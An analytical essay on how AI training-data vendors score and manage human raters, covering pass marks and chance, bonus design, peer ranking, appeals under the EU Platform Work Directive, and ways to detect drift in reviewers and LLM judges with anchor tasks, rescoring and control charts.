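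A pass mark can also apply to a single task. Two reporters interviewed more than 50 data workers for AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*. Many worked for Outlier, the platform through which Scale AI hires raters. One of them, a teacher with a PhD, spent two hours reworking a document. The system flagged two faults. The teacher fixed one but couldn't find the other, and stood to be paid nothing when time ran out, the same as for fixing neither.

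Other rules reward people who do well. Outlier's Oracle Program is a tier for its best raters. In *Outlier Updates to Empower Contributors* (2025), Scale AI promises them additional earning opportunities and faster support. In another announcement, the company adds access to priority projects and describes the program as a step towards rewarding people transparently. Neither announcement gives the score a rater needs, the number of tasks it is based on, or what happens to an Oracle whose scores drop for a week.

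Priority for tasks may be worth more than a cash bonus. In the Communications Workers of America survey, 66% of workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said their employer paid for this time.

Vendors may also suspend people with low scores until they pass another test. In the same survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended, and 88% of those were unpaid during the suspension. When asked about the standards for staying in good standing, 14% said their employer had made them completely clear, 50% found them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. The organisers recruited partly through worker networks, which probably attracted people with complaints, but only a very skewed sample would produce these figures if the standards were clear.

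A former Outlier worker who asked about their suspension got what looked like a template email, and returned three months later only because a manager they knew stepped in. They concluded that an automatic flag was the only reason for the suspension. A worker in India told AlgorithmWatch that Outlier suspended them for an unspecified breach of policy while they were waiting for their first $20 to $30, and never paid them. We cannot tell from the workers' accounts alone whether these suspensions were mistaken. Even a vendor that applies its rules perfectly will remove many good raters by chance.

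### How much of a score is luck

If a vendor checks 40 gold questions at each review and requires 32 right answers (80%), a rater who gets 85% right in the long run has a 13.5% chance of failing each review through bad luck alone. Over eight reviews, the chance of at least one failure is 69%.

| True accuracy | Chance of failing one review | Chance of failing at least once in eight |
|---|---|---|
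| 90% | 1.6% | 12% |
| 85% | 13.5% | 69% |
| 80% | 41% | 98% |
| 75% | 70% | Over 99.9% |

A vendor that held weekly reviews and removed people at the first failure would lose more than two-thirds of the raters who are right 85% of the time within two months. A higher pass mark doesn't avoid the problem. On a 40-question review, a pass mark of 97% allows one mistake, so someone who is right 98% of the time would still fail 19% of reviews.

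Waiting for two failures in a row cuts the 85% rater's risk of removal over eight reviews from 69% to 11%, and still removes 96% of raters whose true accuracy is 75%. However, these weaker raters stay for about three and a half reviews on average instead of one and a half. These figures assume that luck at one review is unrelated to luck at the next, so they don't apply to a rater who keeps meeting the same faulty gold question.

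Vendors can also read each score more sensibly. Suppose true accuracy averages 85% across the pool, with a standard deviation of 4 points. On 40 questions, luck adds a standard deviation of about 5.65 points, so it accounts for more of the variation in scores than real differences between raters do. The best estimate of someone's true accuracy then lies between their score and the pool's average:

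estimate = average + w × (score − average), where w = 4² / (4² + 5.65²) ≈ 0.33

Statisticians call this shrinkage. It turns a score of 80% into an estimate of about 83%, which is above the pass mark in the example. If the rater averages 80% over eight reviews, or 320 questions, w rises to 0.80 and the estimate falls to 81%. The longer record is much better evidence, and a vendor that looks only at the latest review ignores most of it.

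Shrinkage pulls a person's score towards a group average, so its accuracy depends on the comparison group. A doctor who joins a project full of law graduates shouldn't have their medical score pulled towards the law graduates' average. The average also changes as the vendor removes people.

A vendor can misjudge its own incentives for the same reason. A rater who scores 70% can expect about 80% at the next review without changing anything, so a warning sent in between will seem to have worked. Bonuses will seem to reduce effort, because a rater who earns one by scoring 95% can expect about 88% next time. To measure the effect of warnings or bonuses, the vendor would have to withhold them from some raters at random.

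Luck matters even more for tiers, because only the highest scores count. If nobody's work changed, only about 23% of the raters in the top tenth at one review would be in the top tenth at the next. With 320 questions per review, the figure would be about 56%. If a program like Oracle used short records, many of its members would have been lucky recently. However, Scale refers to "consistently" good work, which suggests a longer record.

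### Pass marks and pay that rises with the score

Luck is also central to the economics of bonuses. Liu and colleagues compare two kinds of contract. In one, the rater gets base pay plus a bonus for reaching a pass mark. In the other, pay rises with the score, by the same amount for each successful check.

Their benchmark is a company that can see effort directly and pay for exactly the amount it wants. A real company sees only the results of n checks. Raters dislike unpredictable pay, so the company has to offer more money on average to make up for the risk, or settle for less effort. Liu and colleagues work out how quickly this loss shrinks as the company makes more checks:

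loss with a pass mark ∝ 1 / √(I × n × log n)

loss with steadily rising pay ∝ 1 / (I × n)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to" when n is large. I is the information in one check and equals c²/(1 − c²η²), where η is the effort rate the company would ideally choose. For an expert audit, c is higher when tasks are clear-cut, and for repeated pairs, c equals 1 − δ.

Going from 40 checks to 400 would cut the loss to about a quarter with a pass mark and to a tenth with rising pay. Better checks also help. When the ideal effort rate is 90%, one check with c at 0.9 gives as much information as seven or eight with c at 0.5. Liu and colleagues also prove that no contract can beat the 1/n rate. However, these rates only describe how fast the loss shrinks as checks are added, so they don't guarantee that rising pay is cheaper for a vendor that makes only 20 checks.

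The pass mark works badly because raters adjust their effort in response to it. If effort were fixed, more checks would make a good rater exponentially less likely to miss the bonus. But a rater who is almost certain to pass has little reason to keep trying as hard. In their follow-up paper on golden questions, Liu and colleagues show that as the number of checks grows, the rater's best choice of effort falls towards the pass mark.

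In a made-up example, a vendor pays a $100 bonus to anyone who gets at least 80% of its gold questions right. Each percentage point of accuracy takes effort that the rater values at $2, and the rater tries to maximize average earnings minus the value of that effort.

| Gold questions | Accuracy the rater aims for | Chance of earning the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 88% | 96% |
| 400 | 84% | 99% |
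| 4,000 | 82% | Over 99% |

The more questions there are, the smaller the safety margin a rater needs against bad luck, so better monitoring with the same mark and bonus gives the vendor worse work. The vendor can correct this by raising the mark. With 400 questions, a mark of about 84% would bring the rater back to 88%, and fewer people would miss the bonus by chance than with 40.

When pay rises steadily with agreement, raters have no target score to settle near, because another right answer is worth the same to someone on 70% as to someone on 90%. But pay has to rise steeply when checks are poor. Suppose that raising the effort rate from 80% to 90% takes extra effort that a rater values at $10. If c is 1, as on clear-cut tasks, pay has to rise by $2 for each percentage point of agreement to make that effort worthwhile. If c is 0.16, its value when people split 70 to 30, pay has to rise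 by $12.50 per point. With 40 checks, luck would then move the rater's pay by about $98 in a typical period, compared with $7 on the clear-cut tasks.

Liu and colleagues show that the loss disappears, even with a single check, if raters care only about their average earnings. That assumption seems a poor description of this workforce, since 86% of the people in the Communications Workers of America survey worried about meeting their financial responsibilities.

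The main results assume that raters are averse to risk, that extra effort never gets easier as quality rises, and that better data is worth more to the company but with diminishing returns. Pay must stay within limits that are wide enough to reward any level of effort, and the ideal effort rate must be below 100%. The checks must be independent of each other, and the company must know enough about raters' costs to predict how they will respond to a contract.

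Raters must also be able to choose any effort rate between zero and one. If they had only a few levels, such as careful and careless, the loss under a pass mark would shrink exponentially and a simple bonus would be hard to improve on. A continuous choice seems more realistic for preference labels, because a rater can skim any share of the tasks.

The model leaves out shortcuts, such as always picking the longer answer, which steadily rising pay could reward at every level. It also covers only a single payment, whereas a rater who fails may lose months of future work, so removal acts like a very large bonus for reaching a pass mark. A vendor that pays everyone the same hourly rate, as Mercor mostly does, still in effect offers this bonus if it drops people whose scores are low.

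### What ranking does to effort and to reviews

A vendor can avoid choosing a pass mark by ranking raters against each other. This helps when a batch is unusually hard. If everyone's accuracy drops from 85% to 80%, the failure rate under a fixed pass mark of 80% rises from 13.5% to 41%, while a rule that rewards the top tenth is unaffected. But a rule that removes the bottom tenth will remove people even when all the raters are good.

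Telling people their rank doesn't reliably make them work harder. In Iwan Barankay's *Rankings and Social Tournaments* (2011), Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who learned their rank were less likely to come back for more work, and those who did come back got less done. *Rank Incentives* (2012) reports his later three-year experiment with furniture salespeople, whose sales rose when the company stopped telling them their rank. Neither group's pay depended on rank, so the results reflect the effect of the information alone. A vendor that gives highly ranked raters better projects adds a material reason to try, which might outweigh the discouragement.

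Competition for a prize creates a different problem when people can affect each other's results. In *Tournaments and Office Politics* (2010), Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm paid students to prepare letters and address envelopes by hand. Some earned a fixed amount per envelope, and others could also win a bonus for the best output in their group. In some sessions, the students judged the quality of each other's envelopes, and an independent expert judged it too.

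The prize raised output when students had no influence over each other's results. When they judged each other, those competing for the prize marked their rivals' work down, and output fell. Carpenter and colleagues conclude that people worked less because they expected unfair marks.

Some people game a ranking even when it doesn't affect their pay. In *The Dark Side of Competition for Status* (2014), Charness, Masclet and Villeval paid everyone a flat wage and told them their rank. People worked harder on average, but some gave up part of their earnings to damage a rival's result or inflate their own. In *Peer Review and Competition in the Art Exhibition Game* (2016), Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing had people create pictures and review each other's. Competition made reviews less fair, reduced agreement between reviewers, and led to more rejections without raising the average quality of the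 accepted pictures.

These findings could apply to Outlier, since Scale refers to a "peer-to-peer reviewing process" there. A former Outlier worker with business expertise told the Communications Workers of America that someone without that expertise had marked down their answer. The worker had no way to know whether this was an honest mistake.

The temptation to mark rivals down unfairly is stronger in small groups. In a laboratory group of a few people, lowering one rival's score can decide who wins. When 5,000 raters compete for 500 places in a better tier, a reviewer who is one of them hardly improves their own chances by marking another down. Reviewers also risk their own scores if a senior reviewer checks their decisions. Deliberate sabotage therefore seems most likely in small teams, or where reviewers and raters compete for the last few tasks in a queue.

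The loss of effort could be more widespread than the sabotage, because it depends only on what raters expect. People who don't know how the vendor calculates their score, or who reviewed them, may suspect unfairness that isn't there. A vendor could reduce both problems by having people review only work from projects where they aren't competing, and by never ranking reviewers against the raters they review.

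### Secret criteria, explanation and appeal

Vendors have good reason to keep some criteria secret, because explaining each failed gold question in detail would help people find shortcuts and would use up the questions. Outlier's *Contributor Facing FAQs*, a help page on a demonstration site that may not reflect current policy, gives this reason for not telling people where they went wrong in an automatically scored assessment. It also rules out retakes.

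Forbidding retakes is defensible because they also help weaker raters pass. In the example with 40 questions, a second attempt would reduce an 85% rater's chance of failing from 13.5% to under 2%, but it would also raise a 75% rater's chance of passing from 30% to 51%. Judging all 80 answers together would be more accurate for both raters than letting a pass replace an earlier failure.

Secrecy harms the vendor as well as raters. Someone who doesn't know why a reviewer rejected their work will probably repeat the mistake, and raters can be marked wrong for months because of a faulty gold answer if nobody is allowed to challenge it. Krista Pawloski, who works on Mechanical Turk, told the Communications Workers of America that platforms say they keep quiet about suspensions to stop scammers. She objected that this punishes good people for what bad people do.

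The best evidence for appeals comes from other gig work. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a survey in Texas in which nearly a third of workers had lost access to a platform, and nearly half of those were later cleared. A platform might reinstate someone out of caution, so the error rate isn't necessarily half, but it is far too high for a process without appeals to be safe.

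An appeal also has to examine the evidence. The former Outlier worker said that managers often avoided the work of a proper appeal and told people to raise their average by doing more good tasks. This is reasonable advice for someone who got one unlucky mark, since a single mark matters less in a longer record. It doesn't help someone whose reviewers keep making the same mistake, or someone who has been suspended and can't do more tasks.

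Vendors can avoid much of the conflict by telling raters what good work looks like, which scores count, where the pass mark is and how many tasks a decision rests on, while still hiding which tasks are gold questions. Telling someone that they got 31 of 40 right gives away very little, and lets them see how close the decision was. Outlier has moved a little in this direction with a pilot that lets raters ask for more context on their feedback.

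### The EU Platform Work Directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), covers automated systems that make or support decisions about people's access to tasks, pay, promotion or accounts. It is meant to make platforms tell people, by their first working day, the main factors in those decisions, how much each one counts, and the grounds for suspending an account or refusing payment. Under the directive, platforms must also update people before making changes that affect their working conditions.

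People can also ask for an explanation of any decision such a system made or supported, and discuss it with a contact person with the training and authority to deal with it. The platform must give written reasons if it suspends them, removes them or refuses to pay them. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* adds that they can contest decisions and have a person review the important ones. They can also take their ratings with them when they leave, which could help a good rater who has to start again with another vendor.

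Under these duties, a vendor would apparently have to disclose that accuracy on hidden tests (gold questions) affects removal, and how heavily, but not which tasks are tests.

The directive requires a human to take any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account. Platforms must employ enough people to oversee their automated systems and give them the authority to overrule those systems, and the directive protects them from dismissal for doing so. It is less clear whether someone who spends a few seconds approving each automatic flag has taken the decision.

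The directive probably covers many raters. Its introductory notes include microwork and crowdwork sites as a type of digital labour platform and mention "tagging" as an example of their work. The rules apply wherever the platform is based if the person works in the EU, and the parts about automated decisions also protect the self-employed. People hired through a subcontractor should get the same protection. National courts may have to decide whether a vendor that hires lawyers to write rubrics for weeks at a time is the same sort of business as a site for small tasks.

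The directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which were due by 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to 444.hu's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian summary of a report by EUobserver. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had implemented parts of the directive, and about ten countries had finished consultations or published plans. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reported in late November that eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft. The European Commission can take late countries to court, and the court can fine them.

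The Outlier workers in Portugal and Germany whom AlgorithmWatch interviewed should therefore gain these rights once their governments put the directive into national law. The worker in India who lost $20 to $30 would not, because the directive covers only work done in the EU.

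## How quality scores drift over time

The EU directive lets people take their ratings to another platform, but a rating is only useful to the next vendor if it still means what it meant when the first vendor gave it.

Suppose raters on a project correct answers that a chatbot has drafted. In January, 60 of every 100 drafts are already good and raters fix half of the other 40, so reviewers accept 80. In June, reviewers accept 86, and the average score rises from 80% to 86%. Several changes could explain this. The raters may have improved and now fix 26 of the 40 bad drafts. The chatbot may now get 72 drafts right by itself, with raters still fixing half of the rest. Reviewers may have begun to miss six of the 20 bad answers that remain after correction. Or raters may have learned to make bad answers look good.

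### How steady are human markers?

Exam boards have studied this problem for decades, because a student's grade shouldn't depend on who marked the paper or in which year. Like vendors, they may retrain or dismiss people whose accuracy is poor, as *Rater Accuracy and Training Group Effects in Expert and Supervisor-Based Monitoring Systems* notes.

Individual markers do not score steadily over time. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed a large group who marked the writing paper of a national English exam between 2002 and 2014. Neither their severity nor their consistency was stable, so one year's marking was a poor predictor of the next year's. *Leniency of Raters across Time-Points* describes five managers who rated 238 workers on four occasions. Their leniency followed no predictable pattern, although the same manager was always the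 strictest.

Averages over many markers change much less. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that maths marking stayed stable and that marking of short English answers became slightly harsher. Essay marking became slightly harsher on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The total effect on a student's score was less than one point, on tests with score ranges of 432 to 582 points. The company's business is scoring exams, so it has an interest in this result, but it is plausible that individual changes mostly cancel out in a large pool.

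Vendors may not see the same stability. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, point out that exam companies use very large pools of trained markers, many of them career markers. AI projects often rely on smaller, less trained groups hired for a short time, in which a few unusual people can move the average. Vendors have published almost nothing comparable to the exam studies, so it is hard to say how much their reviewers drift.

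Raters make more mistakes when they are tired, which lowers their scores. But tired reviewers can raise the scores of the raters they review, because they accept more bad work once they stop looking things up.

### When bad answers become rare

Standards may also change because the work itself has improved. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For one group, 50% of the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout. For the other, that share started at 50%, then fell in steps after the first 200 dots, reaching 6% from dot 351 onwards. By the end, students in the second group were calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The first group's judgments didn't change.

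Six more studies tested how robust this was:

| Change to the experiment | Students analysed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Students knew that blue dots would become rarer | 39 | They still widened "blue" |
| Some were asked to be consistent, and some of those could also win $10 for it | 91 | They still widened "blue" |
| Blue dots became rare suddenly | 37 | They still widened "blue" |
| Blue dots became more common, from 6% to 50% | 22 | They narrowed "blue" |
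| Faces, of which fewer and fewer looked threatening | 48 | They saw more neutral faces as threats |
| Research proposals, with unethical ones falling from 33% to 4% | 84 | They rejected more ambiguous proposals |

The chance of a bonus seems to have helped a little. The estimated effect was about 30% smaller among students given both the instruction and the chance of a bonus than among those given neither. The instruction alone did not help.

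Judging the research proposals was the task closest to a rater's job, because students had to read a text and apply a loose concept to it. Suppose raters mark chatbot answers as acceptable or not. In January, 30 of every 100 answers are bad, 20 are borderline and 50 are good, and raters reject the bad ones and a quarter of the borderline ones, so 65 pass. By June, five are bad, 20 are still borderline and 75 are good. Under the January standard 90 would pass, but if raters now reject 60% of the borderline answers, 83 pass. The pass rate then understates the chatbot's improvement, and a borderline answer's chance of passing has dropped from 75% to 40%. A rater who kept to the January standard would now disagree with colleagues more often and could lose the work as a result.

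There is also good evidence for the opposite effect. When people search for something rare, such as a tumour in a scan, they tend to miss a larger share of the cases. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) tried to reconcile the two findings. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a later study of medical images, cites their work as showing that the direction of the effect can depend on whether people learn after each decision if they were right. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, found that how common disease was in one set of images also affected decisions about the next set.

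My best guess would be that both effects occur, on different parts of the job.

Like the students in Levari's experiments, raters who judge tone or helpfulness have no correct answers to learn from, so they may become harsher. Raters who look for made-up statutes are searching for something hidden, and may miss a larger share of them as they become rare. Nobody seems to have tested either effect on paid raters, who work for weeks with written rubrics, whereas Levari's students judged dots for one session.

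Changing standards should affect preference pairs less, because a rater who becomes harsher about both answers will usually still prefer the same one. AI companies also look for prompts that their models handle badly, which may keep bad answers common.

### Changing criteria and ageing gold answers

People also change their minds about what they are looking for. For *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine industry practitioners build automatic checks for a chatbot's work. The chatbot had to name up to three well-known people or things mentioned in each of 100 tweets, and the practitioners marked its answers as good or bad.

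Five of the nine people wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad answer, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for example, began by failing any answer that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing more answers, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, and argue that nobody can fully settle the criteria before grading starts.

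One participant twice gave a bad grade to an answer they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades. A vendor that scored raters on repeated tasks would reward this, although the participant's later opinion may have been better.

The practitioners could change their criteria because the checks were their own. Paid raters usually can't rewrite a rubric, but they can still reinterpret it. They often can't correct work they have submitted, so the first and last labels in a batch may follow different standards. One participant suggested making everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria, which seems an easy precaution for rubric writers.

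Quality scores can become misleading when the AI company changes the guidelines but the gold answers stay the same. If new guidelines reverse the correct answer to 10% of the gold questions and the vendor forgets to update those answers, a careful rater who follows the new guidelines scores 90%, while one who never read them still scores 100%. Gold answers can also go out of date when the guidelines haven't changed, for example when a legislature changes the deadline for returning a deposit.

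tianpan.co's *The Annotator Calibration Gap* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, recommends reviewing gold answers every quarter and not comparing scores from before and after a change. This is sensible, though the post is advice and not evidence that quarterly reviews are frequent enough.

### New models change the tasks and the judges

A better chatbot can raise or lower scores even if the raters don't change. It raises them if raters correct its drafts, as in the example at the start. It lowers agreement between raters if its two answers become harder to tell apart. It also increases the share of accepted stumpers that are flawed.

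A new model can also change the AI judge. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The strictest judge gave scores that were 219 points lower on average than the most lenient one. Five comparisons between an older and a newer model showed what an update can do:

| Update | Average change in scores |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | 45 points higher |
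| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | 133 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | 19 points lower |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | 125 points higher |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | 71 points lower |

If a vendor's judge changed as much as Sonnet did between 4.5 and 4.6, a rater's average score would suddenly drop from 650 to 517, below a pass mark of 600, even though their work hadn't changed.

The vendor would not notice differences like these by checking correlation with human grades. All 12 judges had similar correlations, between 0.47 and 0.56, because correlation doesn't depend on how strict or lenient a judge is overall. Other measures of agreement are more sensitive, and the one Sunkavalli used clearly changed in four of the five updates, but it doesn't show whether the new judge is stricter or more lenient.

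Sunkavalli's results are for essays, not raters' work. Every model was also run through one cloud service, and changes in that service may explain part of the shifts. The shifts are still large enough that a vendor should assume a new judge model scores by a different standard until the vendor has checked.

Rewording a judge's instructions may also change how strict it is. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the Portuguese rubric, the order of the judges from strictest to most lenient stayed nearly the same, but paraphrasing the English rubric changed it considerably. Automatic tuning could similarly change the standard that Scale AI's judge applies, and the company gives no figures on whether it does.

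### Removing raters who disagree

Vendors can cause drift by choosing which raters to keep. Suppose 70 of 100 raters never look up the statutes an answer cites, and 30 always do. One answer in ten cites a convincing fake statute, and everyone judges the other nine correctly. The raters who never check are right 90% of the time and those who always check are right 100% of the time, for an average of 93%.

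A careless rater agrees with a randomly chosen colleague on about 97% of answers, and a careful one on about 93%. If the vendor removes everyone below 95%, it loses all 30 careful raters. Agreement between raters rises from about 96% to 100%, and accuracy falls from 93% to 90%. With three labels per answer, a majority vote would have caught about 22% of the fakes before the removal and none afterward.

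This example is deliberately unfavourable, and the same rule would have improved the data if the careful raters had been the majority. But the agreement rate rises to 100% in both cases, so the vendor can't tell from it whether the data got better or worse.

Raters may also converge without anyone being removed. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, estimated the strictness of essay markers in five successive periods and found that the markers drifted towards the average. This is good if the average marker is right, but the agreement rate would be the same if the average marker were wrong.

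Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest flagging the most extreme 5% of raters on each measure, such as strictness, so that someone can help them improve. This is reasonable for choosing whom to retrain, but it would be harsh as a rule for removal, because removing 5% every month would leave only 54% of the original raters after a year, however good they were.

### Separating good answers from lenient reviewers

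The many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool in exam research, tries to separate the quality of an answer from the strictness of the person who graded it. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish give this formula:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − ρ − τₖ

Pₖ is the probability of grade k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the grade just below it. The log-odds, log(Pₖ/Pₖ₋₁), increase with answer quality (θ). They decrease with task difficulty (δ), reviewer severity (ρ), and the difficulty of the step from grade k−1 to grade k (τₖ). The model includes τₖ because moving from "good" to "excellent" may be harder than moving from "poor" to "fair".

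If the only grades are pass and fail, and quality is 2, task difficulty 0.5, reviewer severity 0 and step difficulty 0.5, the log-odds of passing are 2 − 0.5 − 0 − 0.5 = 1, which is a 73% chance. A reviewer with a severity of 1 lowers the log-odds for the same answer to 0 and its chance of passing to 50%.

The model can only estimate severity if reviewers share tasks. Suppose reviewer A grades only answers about tenancy, reviewer B grades only answers about divorce, and B passes fewer. B may be stricter, or the divorce answers may be worse. Adding one point to B's severity and one point to the quality of every divorce answer leaves every prediction unchanged, so more data of this kind can't show which explanation is right. If both reviewers also grade the same 200 similar answers, and A passes 73% of them while B passes 50%, B is about one point stricter. Reviewers can also be compared through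 a chain of shared tasks, so A and C need none in common if both share some with B.

A vendor can treat one reviewer in January and June as two reviewers with separate severities, but only if the reviewer graded some of the same tasks in both months.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the statistical model to 6,312 ratings that OpenAI had collected from 15 people, who graded summaries of news articles on a seven-point scale. The language model T5 had the highest simple average. After adjustment for the raters' severity and their use of the scale, two models trained on human feedback moved ahead of both T5 and the summaries written by people. So the choice of raters can affect which model looks best. The adjusted order may not be the right one, because many summaries had only one rater and there was no independent measure of quality to check it against.

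The same approach works for AI judges. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) used it to compare nine language models with people who had rated hate speech, and found differences in severity and in how they used the scale. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) caution that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test results for which researchers developed item response models.

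A more basic limit is that the model treats severity as a single number, so it can't capture differences in taste. For example, a reviewer who likes short answers is strict with long ones and lenient with short ones. The model also helps little with preference pairs, because a reviewer's severity applies to both answers and cancels out.

### Anchor tasks and blind rescoring

Anchor tasks link two periods. In the example at the start, the vendor could keep some of January's drafts and mix them in with June's, without telling raters or reviewers which are which. Suppose reviewers accepted 80% of the corrected anchors in January and accept 79% in June, while the overall average has risen from 80% to 86%.

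The vendor first has to check that it used enough anchors. With 100 results in each month, the true change could plausibly be between a fall of 12 points and a rise of 10. With 400 in each month, the range is roughly a fall of 7 to a rise of 5, which excludes a rise of 6.

If the result is reliable, neither better raters nor softer reviewers alone can explain the rise, because either would have raised the anchor scores too. Easier tasks could explain it, as could a form of gaming that works only on the new tasks, or raters who recognise the anchors and take shortcuts on everything else. Reviewers may also have become softer while raters became worse, so that the two changes cancelled out.

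Two more comparisons would help separate these explanations. In blind rescoring, June's reviewers grade finished work from January without seeing its date or original grade. Because the work is the same, a different result means that the reviewers have changed. The vendor could also ask outside experts, whose pay doesn't depend on the outcome, to grade a mixture of January's and June's finished work under one rubric.

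| If this alone caused the rise | Anchor tasks | January's work, rescored in June | Experts' grades, January to June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier tasks | No change | No change | Rise |
| Better raters | Rise | No change | Rise |
| Softer reviewers | Rise | Rise | No change |
| Gaming that works on all tasks | Rise | No change | No change or fall |
| Gaming that works only on new tasks | No change | No change | No change or fall |

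Suppose scores on the anchor tasks are flat and June's reviewers still accept 80% of January's work. If the experts also prefer June's work by about six points, the tasks have probably become easier. If the experts see no improvement, reviewers are rewarding something the experts don't value, and gaming is the most likely cause. If June's reviewers instead accept 86% of January's work, they have become more lenient, and the flat anchor scores mean that raters' work on the anchor tasks has got worse.

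Rescoring can also produce false alarms if the vendor chooses the sample badly. Suppose reviewers accept 80% of work but aren't perfectly consistent. On a second look, they accept 90% of what they accepted before and 40% of what they rejected. If the vendor rescores 50 accepted and 50 rejected answers, reviewers will accept 65 instead of the original 50, and will seem to have become much softer. If it rescores 80 accepted and 20 rejected answers, they will accept 80 again, which correctly shows no change.

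Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, confirmed this problem in a large simulation. The usual tests gave far too many false alarms when the sample contained equal numbers of each grade, but worked well when the sample matched the original distribution. A vendor that wants extra rejected work in the sample can avoid the problem by also having some rejected work graded twice in January. If reviewers accepted 40% of rejected answers on a second look in January, the same figure in June does not indicate drift.

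Anchors become less useful as raters remember or share them, and they go out of date when the law or the guidelines change. They also cover only the kinds of task that existed when the vendor chose them. Reviewers may recognise old chatbot answers by their style. If standards depend on what people have recently seen, a large number of bad old answers could also make reviewers more lenient. It seems best to keep anchors to a small share of the work and replace a few at a time, so that each new set overlaps with the last.

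AI judges are easier to check because they can regrade the same work without boredom affecting the scores. Sunkavalli found that rescoring 20 essays with the old and new versions of a judge had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, took about 100 essays. Adjusting the new scores with 100 human-graded essays removed the false 133-point drop on average, with an error of up to about 13 points in most cases.

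### Control charts

A vendor that scores anchors every week can plot the results on a control chart, a method from factory quality control. The chart has a line at the expected score and limits on either side, usually three standard deviations away. A result outside the limits is a reason to investigate.

With 100 anchors a week and an expected score of 80%, the standard deviation is four points and the limits are 68% and 92%. These limits would quickly catch a large change, such as a faulty update to the AI judge. But if the true score rose to 86%, the weekly score would have about a 2% chance of crossing the upper limit, and the vendor would wait about ten months on average for a warning.

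A cumulative chart is better at catching small, lasting changes. Each week, the vendor subtracts 82 from the percentage score and adds the result to a running total, which resets to zero if it turns negative. The vendor investigates when the total passes 20. If the true score is 86%, the total grows by about four points a week and the warning comes after about six weeks. A second total, which counts points below 78%, would catch a fall.

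False alarms add up if the vendor charts each rater separately. With limits at three standard deviations, about three in 1,000 steady raters will cross them in any week by chance, so the vendor should look more closely at a rater who crosses a limit rather than remove them. The vendor also has to keep the expected score fixed. If it recalculates that score from the last few weeks' results, a slow drift will shift the expected score too and never trigger a warning.

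## Ranked workers on gig platforms and in call centres

Economists have also found drift in freelancers' scores. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) examines a large online marketplace where clients hire freelancers for jobs such as programming, graphic design and data entry. When a job ends, the client rates the freelancer from one to five stars on six criteria, including skill, quality and communication, and the platform combines these ratings into one score. The average score rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of jobs with a perfect score rose from 33% to 85%.

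The platform hides both ratings until both sides have submitted theirs or 14 days have passed, so a freelancer can't see a bad rating and give one back. Fear of a bad rating in return therefore doesn't fully explain why clients' ratings rose. Average ratings also rose in the four other marketplaces the team could get data on, including one for renting homes.

### Separating inflation from better work

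Ratings might have risen because the freelancers got better. An AI training vendor could test this with anchor tasks or blind rescoring, but freelancers' clients won't regrade work years later. Filippas and colleagues instead looked for a second measure of client satisfaction that clients had less reason to inflate.

The platform had created such a measure by asking clients whether they would hire the freelancer again and promising not to show the answer to freelancers or other clients. About 15% of clients answered "probably not" or "definitely not", but fewer than 4% gave three stars or less in public. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28% still gave the freelancer at least four stars. The platform later changed the private question to a score from 0 to 10. Over the next nine months the private scores fell, while the public ratings for the same jobs rose slightly.

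The written comments cover a much longer period. The team trained a model on early comments to predict their star ratings, then applied it to later comments. Actual ratings rose from 3.96 at the beginning of 2006 to 4.86 at the beginning of 2016, but the ratings predicted from the comments reached only 4.25. By this estimate, inflation accounted for 0.61 of the 0.90-star rise, or about 68%. The team also compared the ratings given with identical phrases. Clients who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

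I trust the direction of this result more than the 68%. An earlier version of the paper, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), attributed at least 35% to 45% of the rise to lower standards, and the version published in 2022 says only that inflation explains "much of" it. The 68% is too low if clients' comments also became more generous over time, and too high if satisfied clients began to write blander comments.

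### Why a bad rating becomes costly to give

Filippas and colleagues think clients inflate ratings because giving a bad one has consequences for them too. The freelancer may complain or refuse to help later, and many clients feel guilty about damaging someone's income. As high ratings become normal, a rating that used to be acceptable does more damage, so clients become reluctant to give it too. Quartz describes a Lyft driver who posted an explanation of the star system in his car, with "This driver sucks, fire him slowly" written next to four stars.

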